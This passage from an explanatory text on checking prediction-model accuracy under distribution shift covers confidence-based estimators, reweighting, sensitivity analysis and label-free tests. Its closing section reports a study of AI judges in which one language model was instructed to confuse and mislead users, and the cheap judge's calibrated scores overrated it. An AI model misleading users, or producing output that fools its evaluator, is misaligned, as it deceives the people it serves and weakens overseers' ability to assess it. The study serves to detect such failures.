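So no single estimator works for every kind of shift. In the earlier blood marker example, the marker flags 90 of 100 ill people and 90 of 900 healthy people in the source, and 140 of every 1,000 people in the target. If doctors treat the flag as a diagnosis, 10% of diagnoses in the source are wrong. Under covariate shift, the target has 70 false alarms and about 10 missed cases per 1,000 people, an error rate of about 8%. Under label shift, it has 95 false alarms and 5 missed cases, an error rate of 10%. An estimator that is right under one shift must be wrong under the other. Garg and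 colleagues construct a similar example from two overlapping bell curves, in which the two shifts give different error rates for every classifier.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Many classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses confidence to estimate accuracy without target labels:

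1. Take labelled source cases that the developers kept out of training, and calculate the model's error rate on them. In the age example, this is 8%.
2. Find the confidence threshold below which 8% of these cases fall.
3. Compute the model's confidence for each unlabelled target case. The share that falls below the same threshold is the estimated error rate in the target.

Some predictions below the threshold are correct, and some above it are wrong. These two groups are the same size in the source, so they cancel out in the estimate. The estimate is right in the target only if the two groups are the same size there too.

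Suppose the model's confidence falls below the threshold for 5% of younger people and 20% of older people in the source. If the same is true in the target, ATC estimates an error rate of 15.5%. The model computes its confidence from the covariates alone, so the estimate would still be 15.5% even if the model were wrong about 35% of older people.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text datasets, using the target labels only to check the estimates. The table compares ATC with two simpler methods. The first uses the model's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. The second trains another model on the same data with different random choices, and uses the share of target cases on which the two models disagree as the estimate of the error rate. The figures are average errors in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

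| Target data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| FMoW satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| LIVING-17, same subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| LIVING-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| NONLIVING-26, same subgroups | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| NONLIVING-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

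LIVING-17 and NONLIVING-26 sort pictures into broad categories. In the rows with new subgroups, the target contains kinds of object that were missing from the training data, as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognise others. ATC was the best of these methods in every row, but an estimate wrong by 11 or 18 points isn't much use for deciding whether to deploy a model. An analyst without target labels also doesn't know which row their case resembles.

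Labels from other shifts don't solve this either. Fitting a correction to another confidence-based method, using labelled LIVING-17 images from the familiar subgroups, reduced its average error on new subgroups from 24.4 to 13.3 points. This was still worse than ATC with no correction.

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) provably works in a simple artificial setting where one feature determines the label and a second, misleading feature tends to agree with the label. If only the strength of that agreement changes in the target, ATC's threshold stays correct, and so does its accuracy estimate. But if the informative feature covers a narrower range in the target, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

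### Reweighting under label shift

Another label-free estimator assumes label shift, so its weights depend on the outcome instead of the covariates:

$$E_q[L] = E_p\!\left[\frac{q(Y)}{p(Y)}\,L\right].$$

The difficulty is that $q(Y)$, the frequency of each outcome in the target, is unknown. The analyst can recover it from the model's predictions. In the blood marker example, let $\pi$ be the share of the target population that is ill. Since the marker still flags 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, and 14% of the target population overall,

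$$0.14 = 0.90\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{0.14-0.10}{0.90-0.10} = 0.05.$$

The weights are 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 for ill people and 0.95/0.90 = 1.056 for healthy people. Per 1,000 people in the source, the marker misses 10 ill people and wrongly flags 90 healthy ones, so the weighted error count is 10 × 0.5 + 90 × 1.056 = 100, or 10%.

With more than two outcomes, the analyst solves a set of such equations. Every outcome found in the target must also occur in the source, and the model's predictions must distinguish the outcomes. If the marker flagged ill and healthy people at nearly the same rate, the denominator would be close to zero, and small sampling errors would cause large errors in the estimate.

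The same weights can also be used to check calibration. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, group target cases by predicted probability and use reweighted source labels to estimate how often the outcome occurs in each group. In the blood marker example, this would show that a predicted risk of 50% for flagged people, which is correct in the source, is 18 points too high in the target. They report reliable estimates on standard image collections, and better ones when they supplied the true weights. However, they created the shifts by changing only how common each class was, so the label shift assumption was guaranteed to hold.

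### When several things change at once

Real populations can differ in both covariates and outcomes. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker assumption, sparse joint shift, which allows the outcome and a few covariates to change together. The remaining covariates must keep the same distribution among people who match on the outcome and the changed covariates. For example, customers might become more likely to leave a company in some states and less likely in others, while leavers within each state look the same as before. The remaining covariates must also contain enough information to identify what changed, which is impossible if too many covariates are allowed to shift. The researchers reported errors up to 66% smaller than those of standard methods.

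Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) propose a variant of entropy balancing in *Entropic Projection Alignment*. The analyst divides each covariate, and the model's prediction, into ten bins and then reweights the source to match the target's share in each bin. The researchers prove that the remaining estimation error is at most the sum of two terms. The first measures how much the matched source and target still differ in ways that matter to the model. The second is the lowest combined error that any single model of the chosen type could achieve in both populations. This second term can be large if the same covariates go with different outcomes in the target, and the researchers say no reweighting method can then be expected to work. An analyst can't calculate it without target labels.

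Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on tables of personal and financial data. They created shifts by splitting people on one feature and moving most of one half to the target. When only covariates shifted, the method's estimates for the most harmful shifts were off by 0.9 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for importance weights from an ordinary classifier. When they also changed how common the outcome was, the average errors were 6.4 and 24.9 points. Chen and colleagues' method was off by at least 22 points in these cases, although one version did slightly better than the new method in two of the eight groups of artificial shifts. In United States census data from different states and years, the new method was off by 5.5 points and the classifier weights by 16.7 for shifts that raised the model's error by 24 to 34 points.

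These are large improvements, but the new method still missed nearly a quarter of the harmful covariate shifts. The artificial shifts also somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers left a tenth of the moved half in the source. They never tested these shifts with that half completely removed from the source.

The recorded covariates can also be wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Suppose the records show more subscribers with no recent activity. These subscribers may have stopped listening, which makes them more likely to leave, or a software fault may have replaced their activity records with zeros, which has no effect on whether they leave. The covariates alone may not distinguish these cases.

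The researchers simulated both changes and estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. They compared importance weights with optimal transport, which pairs target records with source records and carries over the source labels. The figures are average errors in the estimated score.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weights | Optimal transport |
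|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity records were lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption was true. When both changes occurred, assuming that nothing had changed worked better than either method.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the target data's fault in the labelled source data. If the analyst sees from the logs that half the activity records failed to load, they blank half the activity records in the source. They then weight the source by covariates that the fault didn't affect, and score the model on the result. Across twelve public datasets with missing-data faults, the average error in estimated F1 was 0.026, compared with 0.040 for importance weights and 0.048 for assuming no change. But on a loan dataset with the same kind of fault, assuming no change was more accurate,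 with an error of 0.029 compared with 0.034 for the new method.

The researchers inserted the faults themselves and, in the main tests, assumed that the analyst had identified all of them. In a simulated deployment where labels took 37 days to arrive, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week. The fall would have happened even without the faults, and it came as the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The researchers did not establish why the fall happened.

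### Groups that the source cannot describe

Sometimes the source has no labels for part of the target. If the source in the age example contained no older people, the analyst would have an error rate for only the younger 30% of the target. Even if that rate were the same in the target, the overall error could be anything from 0.3 × 5% = 1.5% to 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 100% = 71.5%. Weighting can't narrow this range, because there are no older people to weight. The analyst could extrapolate from the younger people, but would have to assume that the trend continues at older ages.

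It is sometimes possible to say more when a group is missing for only one outcome. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2026) use 11,788 bird pictures in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*. The labelled source has landbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, but no waterbirds on water. A model trained on this source could learn that any bird on water is a landbird. The target contains all four groups, with known backgrounds but no labels for the birds.

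Ying and colleagues assume that pictures of each kind of bird on each background look the same in both populations. They also need some type of water picture that occurs with landbirds but never with waterbirds. Suppose this type makes up 10% of the source's pictures of landbirds on water, and 4% of all water pictures in the target. By the first assumption, it also makes up 10% of the target's pictures of landbirds on water, so landbirds must account for 4/10 = 40% of the target's water pictures and waterbirds the other 60%.

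The analyst can then work out the chance that a particular picture shows a waterbird. If another type of picture makes up 5% of the source's landbirds on water, landbirds of that type should make up 40% × 5% = 2% of the target's water pictures. If the type as a whole makes up 5% of the target's water pictures, the remaining 3% must be waterbirds, so a picture of this type has a 3/5 = 60% chance of showing one.

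The method beat two simpler ones in most of the researchers' tests, but could do worse than they did when another group was also very rare. It also depends on knowing that some of the pictures contain no waterbirds on water, even though nobody has a labelled picture of one.

Lenders observe repayment only for applicants they approve. If a lender refuses everyone below a certain credit score, there is no overlap below that score. If loan officers use their own judgement, overlap may hold, but conditional exchangeability is doubtful because officers may act on unrecorded information.

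Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical records and 200 of them would default. Loan officers approve 600, of whom 60 default, and refuse 400, of whom 140 would have defaulted. A model fitted to the approved loans predicts a 10% risk for every applicant. This is perfectly calibrated for approved applicants, but the true risk is 35% for refused applicants and 20% for all applicants. Reweighting by covariates does not change this prediction, because the approved and refused applicants have the same covariates.

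Waiting will not show whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because there is no loan to repay. The lender gets a label only if it approves some people whom it would normally refuse. By contrast, researchers could check the electrocardiogram models on patients whom doctors had never tested, because those patients still either had a cardiac event or didn't. The loan data that Leest and colleagues used contain only issued loans, so their error figures apply to borrowers, not to all applicants.

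### Reporting a range

An analyst who doubts conditional exchangeability can calculate how much the estimated accuracy would change if the assumption were wrong by different amounts. This is a sensitivity analysis. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, do this with an exponential tilt model:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\eta y}\,p(y \mid x)}{E_p\big[e^{\eta Y} \mid x\big]}.$$

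The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The researchers also allow any fixed increasing function of $y$ in place of $y$ in the exponent.) For an outcome coded 0 or 1, where $\mu(x)$ is its probability in the source, the formula becomes

$$q(Y=1 \mid x) = \frac{e^{\eta}\mu(x)}{e^{\eta}\mu(x) + 1 - \mu(x)}.$$

The parameter $\eta$ measures how far conditional exchangeability fails. For people with given covariates, the odds of the outcome are $e^{\eta}$ times as high in the target as in the source, so conditional exchangeability holds when $\eta = 0$. In the loan example, the odds of default are 0.10/0.90 for approved applicants and 0.35/0.65 for refused ones. The second is 4.85 times the first, so $\eta = 1.58$. Equivalently, among applicants with the same records, the odds of refusal were 4.85 times as high for those who would default as for those who would repay.

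To use the model, the analyst estimates $\mu(x)$ from the source and picks a value of $\eta$. The formula then gives each target person's probability of the outcome. The analyst uses these probabilities to calculate each person's expected loss and averages the losses over the target. The analyst repeats this for other values of $\eta$ and reports the resulting range.

In the age example, suppose the outcome is an illness and the model predicts that everyone will stay well. Its error rate in each age group is then the share who fall ill.

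| $\eta$ | Odds multiplied by | Younger | Older | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.69 | 0.5 | 2.6% | 11.1% | 8.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 5.0% | 20.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.69 | 2 | 9.5% | 33.3% | 26.2% |

Assuming the odds of illness at each age differ by at most a factor of two between the populations, the analyst would report an error rate between 8.5% and 26.2%. Under conditional exchangeability, the error rate would be 15.5%.

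For outcomes coded 0 or 1, this model includes both covariate shift, where $\eta = 0$, and label shift, where everyone's odds change by the same factor. In the blood marker example, that factor is (50/950)/(100/900) = 0.47, so $\eta = -0.75$. An analyst who didn't know which kind of shift had occurred could report an error rate of 8% to 10%.

A single $\eta$ changes everyone's odds by the same factor, so the model cannot represent a shift that differs between groups. If the illness rate rose to 35% among older people and stayed at 5% among younger people, $\eta$ would have to be 0.77 for the older group and 0 for the younger. Estimates for binary outcomes also lose some of their double robustness. In the version that allows flexible machine learning, a correct membership model no longer makes up for a wrong outcome model.

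An analyst can make almost any model look unreliable by allowing $\eta$ to be large enough, so the choice of range can seem arbitrary. Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest choosing $\eta$ using outside knowledge of how common the outcome is in the target. For any assumed frequency, analysts can solve for the $\eta$ that makes the average predicted probability in the target equal to it. A doctor may have no opinion about $\eta$ but may well know roughly what share of such patients die within ten years.

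The researchers demonstrate this with an American study of heart surgery. The source was 430 patients who declined to join a randomised trial but had surgery, and the target was 337 trial participants who had surgery. About 18.6% of the source patients died within ten years. The researchers considered death rates in the target from half to double that (9.3% to 37.2%), which gave values of $\eta$ from −0.95 to 1.25. Across these values, the model's estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. This range is wide, given that predicting an 18.6% risk for every source patient would score about 0.15.

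The researchers still chose to halve and double the death rate, so this reply still requires judgement, but about a death rate rather than $\eta$. A registry or an earlier study can inform that judgement. If the death rate is known precisely, the range can be narrow, although it still depends on the tilt model having the right form.

They also reply that the analyst can ask how large a violation would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose an organisation in the age example will use the model only if its error rate is below 20%. The estimate reaches 20% when the odds of illness at each age are about 38% higher in the target than in the source. The organisation then has to judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

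## Tests that need no labels from the target

An analyst with no outcomes from the target group can still use indirect tests to gather evidence on whether a model's accuracy carries over. They can compare covariates between the source and target groups, test how well the model transfers between places that do have labels, check its predictions at a coarser scale, or predict a different outcome that a census has recorded everywhere. If they have only published survey estimates, they can fit a model to some of them and test it on the rest.

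### Comparing covariates with a classifier

The classifier that supplies importance weights can also test whether the populations differ. The analyst pools people from both populations, trains the classifier on half of them to predict which population each person came from, and scores it on the other half. If the covariates have the same distribution in both populations (the null hypothesis, $p(x) = q(x)$), no classifier can beat chance, and the AUC should be about 0.5.

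The test can reject even when overlap holds. In the age example, 20% of the source and 70% of the target are older, so the best classifier gives older people a higher probability of belonging to the target. Its AUC is 0.7 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.75. The first term covers pairs with an older target person and a younger source person, and the second counts ties as half. This AUC is far above the chance value of 0.5, yet 200 of every 1,000 source people are older, which is enough to estimate the error rate for that group.

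Overlap can also fail without a noticeable effect on the AUC. Suppose 2% of target people are of a kind that never occurs in the source, and the rest have the same distribution as the source. Even a classifier that identifies everyone in that 2% has an AUC of only 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, which is hard to tell from chance with 1,000 people in each sample.

The analyst therefore also has to look at the extreme probabilities. In samples of equal size, a probability of 0.99 means about 99 target people for every source person with those covariates. If the target sample is ten times as large, even covariates that are equally common in both populations give a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91, so the analyst should compare the odds with the ratio of the sample sizes. Probabilities near 0 are harmless here because they belong to source people with few counterparts in the target.

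The result also depends on which covariates the classifier uses. A classifier given postcodes can separate two towns perfectly, even if postcodes are unrelated to the model's errors. Leaving postcodes out restores overlap, but the analyst must then assume that conditional exchangeability holds without them.

Good overlap is not evidence for that assumption. In the blood marker example, flagged and unflagged people are common in both populations, so overlap is good, but checking it can't distinguish covariate shift from label shift.

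### Comparing several labelled sources

If several sources have labels, an analyst can test conditional exchangeability among them. The null hypothesis is that the outcome is independent of the source, given the covariates. Jaić (2025) tests a weaker version in a master's thesis on randomised trials, *A recursive clustering scheme for identifying transportable subgroups between multiple RCT populations*. The null hypothesis there is that people with the same covariates and treatment have the same average outcome in every trial. An analyst can use the same test for a prediction model by dropping the treatment terms.

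The test compares two regressions. The pooled regression has one set of coefficients for everyone, and the separate regression has a set for each source. The separate regression always fits at least as well, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

$$F = \frac{(RSS_0 - RSS_1)/(k_1 - k_0)}{RSS_1/(n - k_1)}.$$

Here $RSS$ is the sum of squared errors, $k$ is the number of coefficients, and $n$ is the number of people. Subscript 0 marks the pooled regression, and subscript 1 marks the regression with separate coefficients for each source. Suppose two sources have 100 people each, and fitting three coefficients to each source instead of three overall reduces the sum of squared errors from 440 to 400. Then $F$ = (40/3)/(400/194) = 6.5. This exceeds the 5% threshold of about 2.7, so the analyst rejects the hypothesis that the sources share one relation.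 For outcomes coded 0 or 1, a similar test compares the likelihoods of two logistic regressions.

This works only if the regression has the right form. Suppose the outcome equals $x^2$ in two sources, but $x$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the first and from 2 to 3 in the second. The best-fitting straight lines have slopes of 1 and 5, so a test that compares these lines would reject the hypothesis that the two sources share the same relation, even though they do.

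Jaić measured this problem in simulations with six trials. In one set, all six trials had the same treatment effect, but the covariates were centred on different values in two groups of trials. As the effect became less linear, the rate of false rejections rose from the intended 5% to almost 100%. In another set, the two groups had different effects but the same covariates, and the chance of detecting the difference fell to about 25%. The false rejections are a particular problem because they occur when covariates differ between sources, which is also when an analyst most needs to transport results. Jaić suggests checking for covariate differences separately with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that finds the function of the covariates whose average differs most between two samples, and using more flexible tests if the relation may be curved.

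The test gave conflicting results for real trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia. When Jaić dropped every patient with a missing value, three trials with 908 patients remained, and the test did not reject (p = 0.08). Three other ways of handling missing values kept five trials and between 1,649 and 2,497 patients, and all gave p-values below one in a million. The test may not have rejected in the smaller analysis because there were too few patients or because the trials that differed were left out. The rejections may reflect real differences, or a wrong regression form combined with different covariates.

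Even if a passing result were reliable, it would apply only to the average outcome, and the earlier example of household incomes showed that equal averages don't guarantee equal squared errors.

An analyst can also treat each labelled source in turn as a mock target. They hide its outcomes, estimate the model's accuracy there from the other sources, and compare the estimate with the actual accuracy. The null hypothesis is that the two agree apart from sampling error. Unlike a p-value, the comparison shows how far off the estimate is. Reps's study of five healthcare databases, described earlier, held out each database in this way.

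The held-out sources can also help set the range in a sensitivity analysis. If the odds of illness at each age never differed by more than 15% between a held-out source and the others, the 38% difference that would have changed the decision in the earlier example would look less plausible. But a few sources provide little evidence about the worst case. With five sources, there's about a one in six chance that the target's difference is larger than any of those five, even if the target is like another random draw from the same collection of places. Targets are rarely random draws, since the places with good records may differ from those without them.

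A good overall result in a mock target can hide a subgroup where the model does badly. *The Lifecycle of a Statistical Model* (Ali, Cauchois and Duchi, 2021) proposes a test for finding such subgroups when labels exist. Each person in the mock target gets a rank, which is the share of source errors in the same subgroup that are no larger than that person's error. If the model's errors have the same distribution in the source and the mock target, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-value for a subgroup is twice the average of one minus the rank, with a further correction for testing many subgroups. The test is cautious, since an average rank of 0.9 would mean that the errors had become much larger, yet it gives a p-value of 0.2 even before that correction.

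### Checking the model at an intermediate scale

Sometimes labels exist at a finer scale than the one used to fit the model, but a coarser scale than the one where people will use it. In *Geographic distribution of the global agricultural workforce every decade*, Ormaza Zulueta, Miller and Mehrabi (2024) estimated the share of workers employed in agriculture for grid squares about 10 km across. They had national figures for 172 countries and about 90,000 records for provinces, counties and similar units in 37 countries, but no labels for the squares. Their model predicts the share from income per person, population density, the rural share of the population and the amount of farmland.

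For each world region with subnational figures, the researchers replaced those figures with national ones, refitted the model, and predicted the figures they had removed. This tested the hypothesis that relations found at the coarse scale also hold at the finer one. They compared errors rather than running a formal significance test.

When the fitting data included other subnational units from the same countries, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points. When the data included only national figures for the region being tested, the error was 7.9 points in Northern America, about 9 in Central America, Southern Europe and Eastern Europe, and 10.3 in South America. It was 4.8 points in East Asia, although the paper's main list of countries with subnational records includes none there. Northern Europe, Western Europe, and Australia and New Zealand had errors of 3.3 to 3.6 points, but these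 low errors are weaker evidence of accuracy because few people in those regions work in agriculture. If the true shares were mostly between 1% and 8%, a model with an error of 3.5 points might barely distinguish one province from another.

The results show that moving to a finer scale can double the error, but they include none for Africa or South Asia. The model estimates that South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa had 676 million of the world's 1.22 billion agricultural workers in 2020, or 55%.

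The researchers also had to assume that the relations hold at scales finer than those they could check. Robinson's formula shows why checks at larger scales can't guarantee this. For example, richer provinces may have fewer farm workers, while within a province the richer squares are the ones with irrigated farms. The model also gives every square in a district the same income per person, so it can't use differences in income between those squares.

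Ormaza Zulueta and colleagues also offer maps scaled to match official figures. Suppose two squares have equal populations and predicted shares of 20% and 40%, but the official figure for the whole area is 36%. Multiplying both predictions by 1.2 gives 24% and 48%, which average 36%. These scaled predictions would match the official figure even if the true shares were 48% and 24%, so the match is no evidence that the predictions for individual squares are right.

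### Predicting something the census does record

Poverty maps usually combine a survey that records income with a census that doesn't. Analysts use the survey to estimate how income depends on covariates such as housing and schooling, and apply the result to census records for each town. This assumes that households with the same covariates are equally likely to be poor in every town of the region, which Tarozzi and Deaton had questioned in earlier work. *Can Census Data Alone Signal Heterogeneity in the Estimation of Poverty Maps?* (Tarozzi, 2010) proposes a way to look for violations of this assumption without any income data from the towns.

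The idea is to make a map of something the census records for everyone, such as literacy:

1. Draw a sample from the census that imitates a household survey.
2. Use it to model literacy from the other covariates, leaving out schooling.
3. Predict the literacy rate in every town, with a 95% confidence interval, and check whether the interval contains the rate in the census.
4. Repeat this with new samples, and record how often each town's interval contains the truth. This is its coverage.

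If the relation between literacy and the other covariates is the same everywhere and the model is adequate, coverage should be about 95% in every town. Low coverage in a town suggests that the relation is different there, which is a reason to suspect that the relation between income and the covariates is different too.

Tarozzi supports that last step with a simple economic model. Each person divides an income $Y$ among three goods in shares $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$, so the quantity bought of good $j$ is $x_j = \alpha_j Y/p_j$, where $p_j$ is its local price. Rearranging gives

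$$\ln Y = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{p_1p_2}{\alpha_1\alpha_2} + \tfrac12\ln x_1 + \tfrac12\ln x_2, \qquad \ln x_1 = \ln\frac{\alpha_1p_2}{\alpha_2p_1} + \ln x_2.$$

The first equation predicts income from purchases, as a poverty map does, and the second predicts one purchase from another, as the literacy test does. Local prices appear in both, so the key assumption is that the same local conditions disturb both relations.

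However, the prices enter the equations differently. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, and both prices are 10% higher in one town. The same purchases then imply a 10% higher income, so the poverty map is wrong there. The ratio $p_2/p_1$ hasn't changed, so the second relation is the same as elsewhere and the proxy test doesn't detect the error. If one price rises and the other falls by the same proportion, the proxy test signals a problem even though the income relation is unchanged.

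In simulations of this economy, small price differences between areas lowered coverage for both poverty and the proxy. Checking coverage on the proxy would have revealed the problem but understated it. When the relative price of the two goods varied by about 2% between areas, average coverage fell to 76% for poverty and 84% for the proxy. When it varied by about 4%, coverage fell to 59% and 73%.

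The Mexican census of 2000 did record income, so Tarozzi could compare the proxy maps with a poverty map of the same 530 municipalities in three states. The table gives the share of municipalities where coverage was below 75%.

| State | Poverty | Literacy | Access to a toilet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiapas | 35.2% | 36.1% | 17.6% |
| Oaxaca | 37.5% | 43.8% | 34.2% |
| Veracruz | 38.5% | 44.5% | 39.6% |

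An analyst with only the literacy results would have been right to distrust the poverty map's confidence intervals. The toilet results for Chiapas look better mainly because their intervals were very wide, averaging 57 percentage points, compared with 33 for poverty. A model can pass a coverage test just by giving wide intervals.

These figures show that the maps had similar problems overall, but not that they failed in the same municipalities. A second exercise, with 21,406 households in poor rural communities and seven states as the areas, is less encouraging on this point. In Guerrero, coverage was 83% for poverty but only 23% for literacy, 24% for sanitation and 18% for employment. In Querétaro, coverage was higher for literacy (86%) than for poverty (68%). Across the seven states, the correlation between coverage for poverty and coverage for literacy was only 0.04. Another rule for choosing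 covariates reduced the gap in Guerrero but did not close it.

Tarozzi warns that this is not a formal test of a poverty map, because either relation can be stable while the other varies. It also can't detect a change between the census and a survey taken in a different year. The Mexican results support using it as a general warning about a region, but not using it to decide which towns' estimates to trust.

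### Splitting one set of estimates in two

Statistical agencies often publish only an estimate and its sampling variance for each area, and keep the individual survey records private. An analyst who fits a model to all of these direct estimates has no data left to test it on. The analyst could hold out whole areas, but that would test how well the model predicts areas with no survey data, rather than how much it improves the estimates in areas that have some.

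Data thinning creates a test set without removing any areas. Kawano, Parker and Li (2026), in *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation*, study how well it works. Suppose area $i$ has a true value $\theta_i$ and a direct estimate $y_i$, which is normally distributed around $\theta_i$ with known variance $d_i$. The analyst chooses a fraction $\varepsilon$ for fitting, draws random noise $z_i$ with mean 0 and variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d_i$, and sets

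$$y_i^{(1)} = \varepsilon y_i + z_i, \qquad y_i^{(2)} = (1-\varepsilon)y_i - z_i.$$

The two parts add up to $y_i$. Dividing them by $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ gives two new estimates of $\theta_i$. For example, suppose a town's estimated poverty rate is 30% with a standard error of 4 points. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the noise drawn is +1 point, the parts are 16 and 14, and the new estimates are 32% and 28%. Each has a standard error of 5.7 points, as if it came from half the original respondents.

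It may seem impossible for two parts of one number to be independent. They share the sampling error in $y_i$, which makes them rise and fall together, but the noise pushes them in opposite directions. The covariance is

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d_i - \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d_i = 0,$$

and for normally distributed variables like these, zero covariance means independence.

The analyst fits each candidate model to the first set of estimates and measures its squared error against the second, subtracting $d_i/(1-\varepsilon)$ to allow for the noise in the test estimates. The aim is to find the candidate with the smallest error, so there's no null hypothesis in the usual sense. The winning model did better than the other candidates on these areas, but all of them may be poor.

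The method requires knowing the variance, but agencies estimate it from the same survey, and the estimate can be unreliable for small samples. If the published variance is too low, the added noise is too small to cancel the shared sampling error, so the two parts are positively correlated. A model that fits random fluctuations in the first part then looks better than it should on the second.

Thinning also tends to favour simple models, because having less information for fitting harms complex ones more. Kawano and colleagues tested this on employment rates in 281 areas of California, treating a large set of individual records as the full population. The candidate models had between 3 and 60 terms for describing geographical patterns, and about 15 was best. When less than half the information was used for fitting, thinning chose models with 7 to 12 too few terms on average. When nearly all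 of it was used for fitting, the test estimates were too noisy to be useful. Kawano and colleagues recommend using 50–70% of the information for fitting and averaging over about five random splits.

They then compared thinning with other methods at three sampling rates. The table gives the typical error in the chosen number of terms. DIC measures how well a model fits the data and subtracts a penalty for complexity. Empirical simulation adds noise to the published estimates and treats the originals as the truth.

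| Method | 0.75% sampled | 1.25% sampled | 1.75% sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data thinning | 9.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| DIC | 7.0 | 6.8 | 10.6 |
| Empirical simulation | 10.7 | 6.8 | 3.7 |

Thinning was the most consistent of the three, but DIC did better with the smallest samples, where analysts rely most on models. Averaging over more splits can't fix this entirely, because every split starts from the same survey. If the survey misses poor households in one town, the poverty estimates from both parts of the split are too low there, and a model that reproduces the mistake gets a good score.

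### A change that all five would miss

Suppose the main employer in one district cuts wages, and a later national survey has no respondents there. Tests without labels from the district would miss the resulting fall in income. The residents have the same houses, schooling and jobs as before, so their covariates still overlap with those of people elsewhere. The relation between income and covariates has not changed in the surveyed districts, and a model fitted to provinces still predicts those districts well. Literacy is as predictable as before, and data thinning cannot be used because there is no direct estimate from the district to split.

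A ministry could run all five tests, get no warning, and still underestimate poverty in the district. The tests use covariates, other places, a coarser scale, a different outcome or existing survey estimates, none of which contains the district residents' incomes.

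## Tests that use a few labels from the target

A small survey could have revealed what the label-free tests missed in the district where the main employer cut wages. Suppose the model predicts an average household income of 50 there. The ministry visits 100 households chosen at random and subtracts each one's predicted income from its actual income. These differences, the residuals, average −4 and have a standard deviation of 15. The standard error of the average is 15/√100 = 1.5, so the average is 2.7 standard errors below zero. If the predictions were right on average, a result this far from zero would occur less than 1% of the time.

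This is the mean residual test. For a prediction $f(x)$, the null hypothesis is

$$E_q[\,Y - f(X)\,] = 0.$$

The test requires a random sample from the target. If richer households are more likely to answer the door, the residuals describe only the households that answered.

A model can pass this test and still be inaccurate, because large errors in opposite directions can average out. The same labels give a direct estimate of accuracy. In the age example, the target's error rate could be 15.5% or 26%, depending on how often the model was wrong about older people there. If the true rate were 26%, a test of the 15.5% figure using labels for 100 randomly chosen people from the target would reject that figure about 78% of the time.

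### Checking the scores of an AI judge

Companies often compare versions of a language model by having a second model, called a judge, score the responses. This is cheap, but judges tend to give longer answers higher scores regardless of quality. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes collecting more expensive ratings for a small sample of one system's responses, learning how those ratings depend on the judge's scores, and using that relation to predict the expensive ratings of other systems' responses. The first system's responses are the source, a new system's responses are the target, and the expensive ratings are the labels. Both systems can receive the same user prompts, but the new one may write in a style that the judge scores too highly.

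They learn the relation with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as its input rises. The input is the judge's score, either alone or combined with the response's length. They then apply the mean residual test to each new system.

The researchers tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Five systems answered every prompt. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and the costlier ratings came from GPT-5, at about 16 times the price. Both rated responses from 0 to 100, and the researchers rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1.

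| System | Description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Llama 3.3 70B with standard instructions | Source of the calibration |
| Clone | The same, with a different random seed | Passed |
| Premium | The larger Llama 3.1 405B | Passed |
| Parallel universe | Llama 3.3 70B, told to imagine many possible responses and pick the best for the user | Passed |
| Unhelpful | Llama 3.3 70B, told to confuse and mislead the user | Failed, with a mean residual of −0.31 |

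The researchers divided the 5% significance level by four because they ran four tests. The unhelpful system's p-value was below 0.001. Its calibrated scores were too high by 0.31 on average, nearly a third of the scale. The researchers recommend that an analyst in this position either recalibrate with labels from the new system or report no score for it.

Landesberg and Narayan say the error did not affect the ranking, because the unhelpful system's corrected score was about 0.48 and the others scored about 0.75. But 0.48 is probably the uncorrected score. If it were the corrected score, the uncorrected score would be 0.79, which would put the unhelpful system first. Four of the ten pairs of systems include it, so at most 60% of pairs would then be in the right order, but the paper reports 94% on average.

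The more expensive ratings also came from a model, GPT-5, which received the same instructions as the cheaper one. The three passes are evidence that the calibrated scores match GPT-5's ratings on average, but not that people would agree with either. If both models overrate confident answers, for example, the error won't show up in the residuals. The researchers note that the more expensive ratings would normally come from people or business outcomes.

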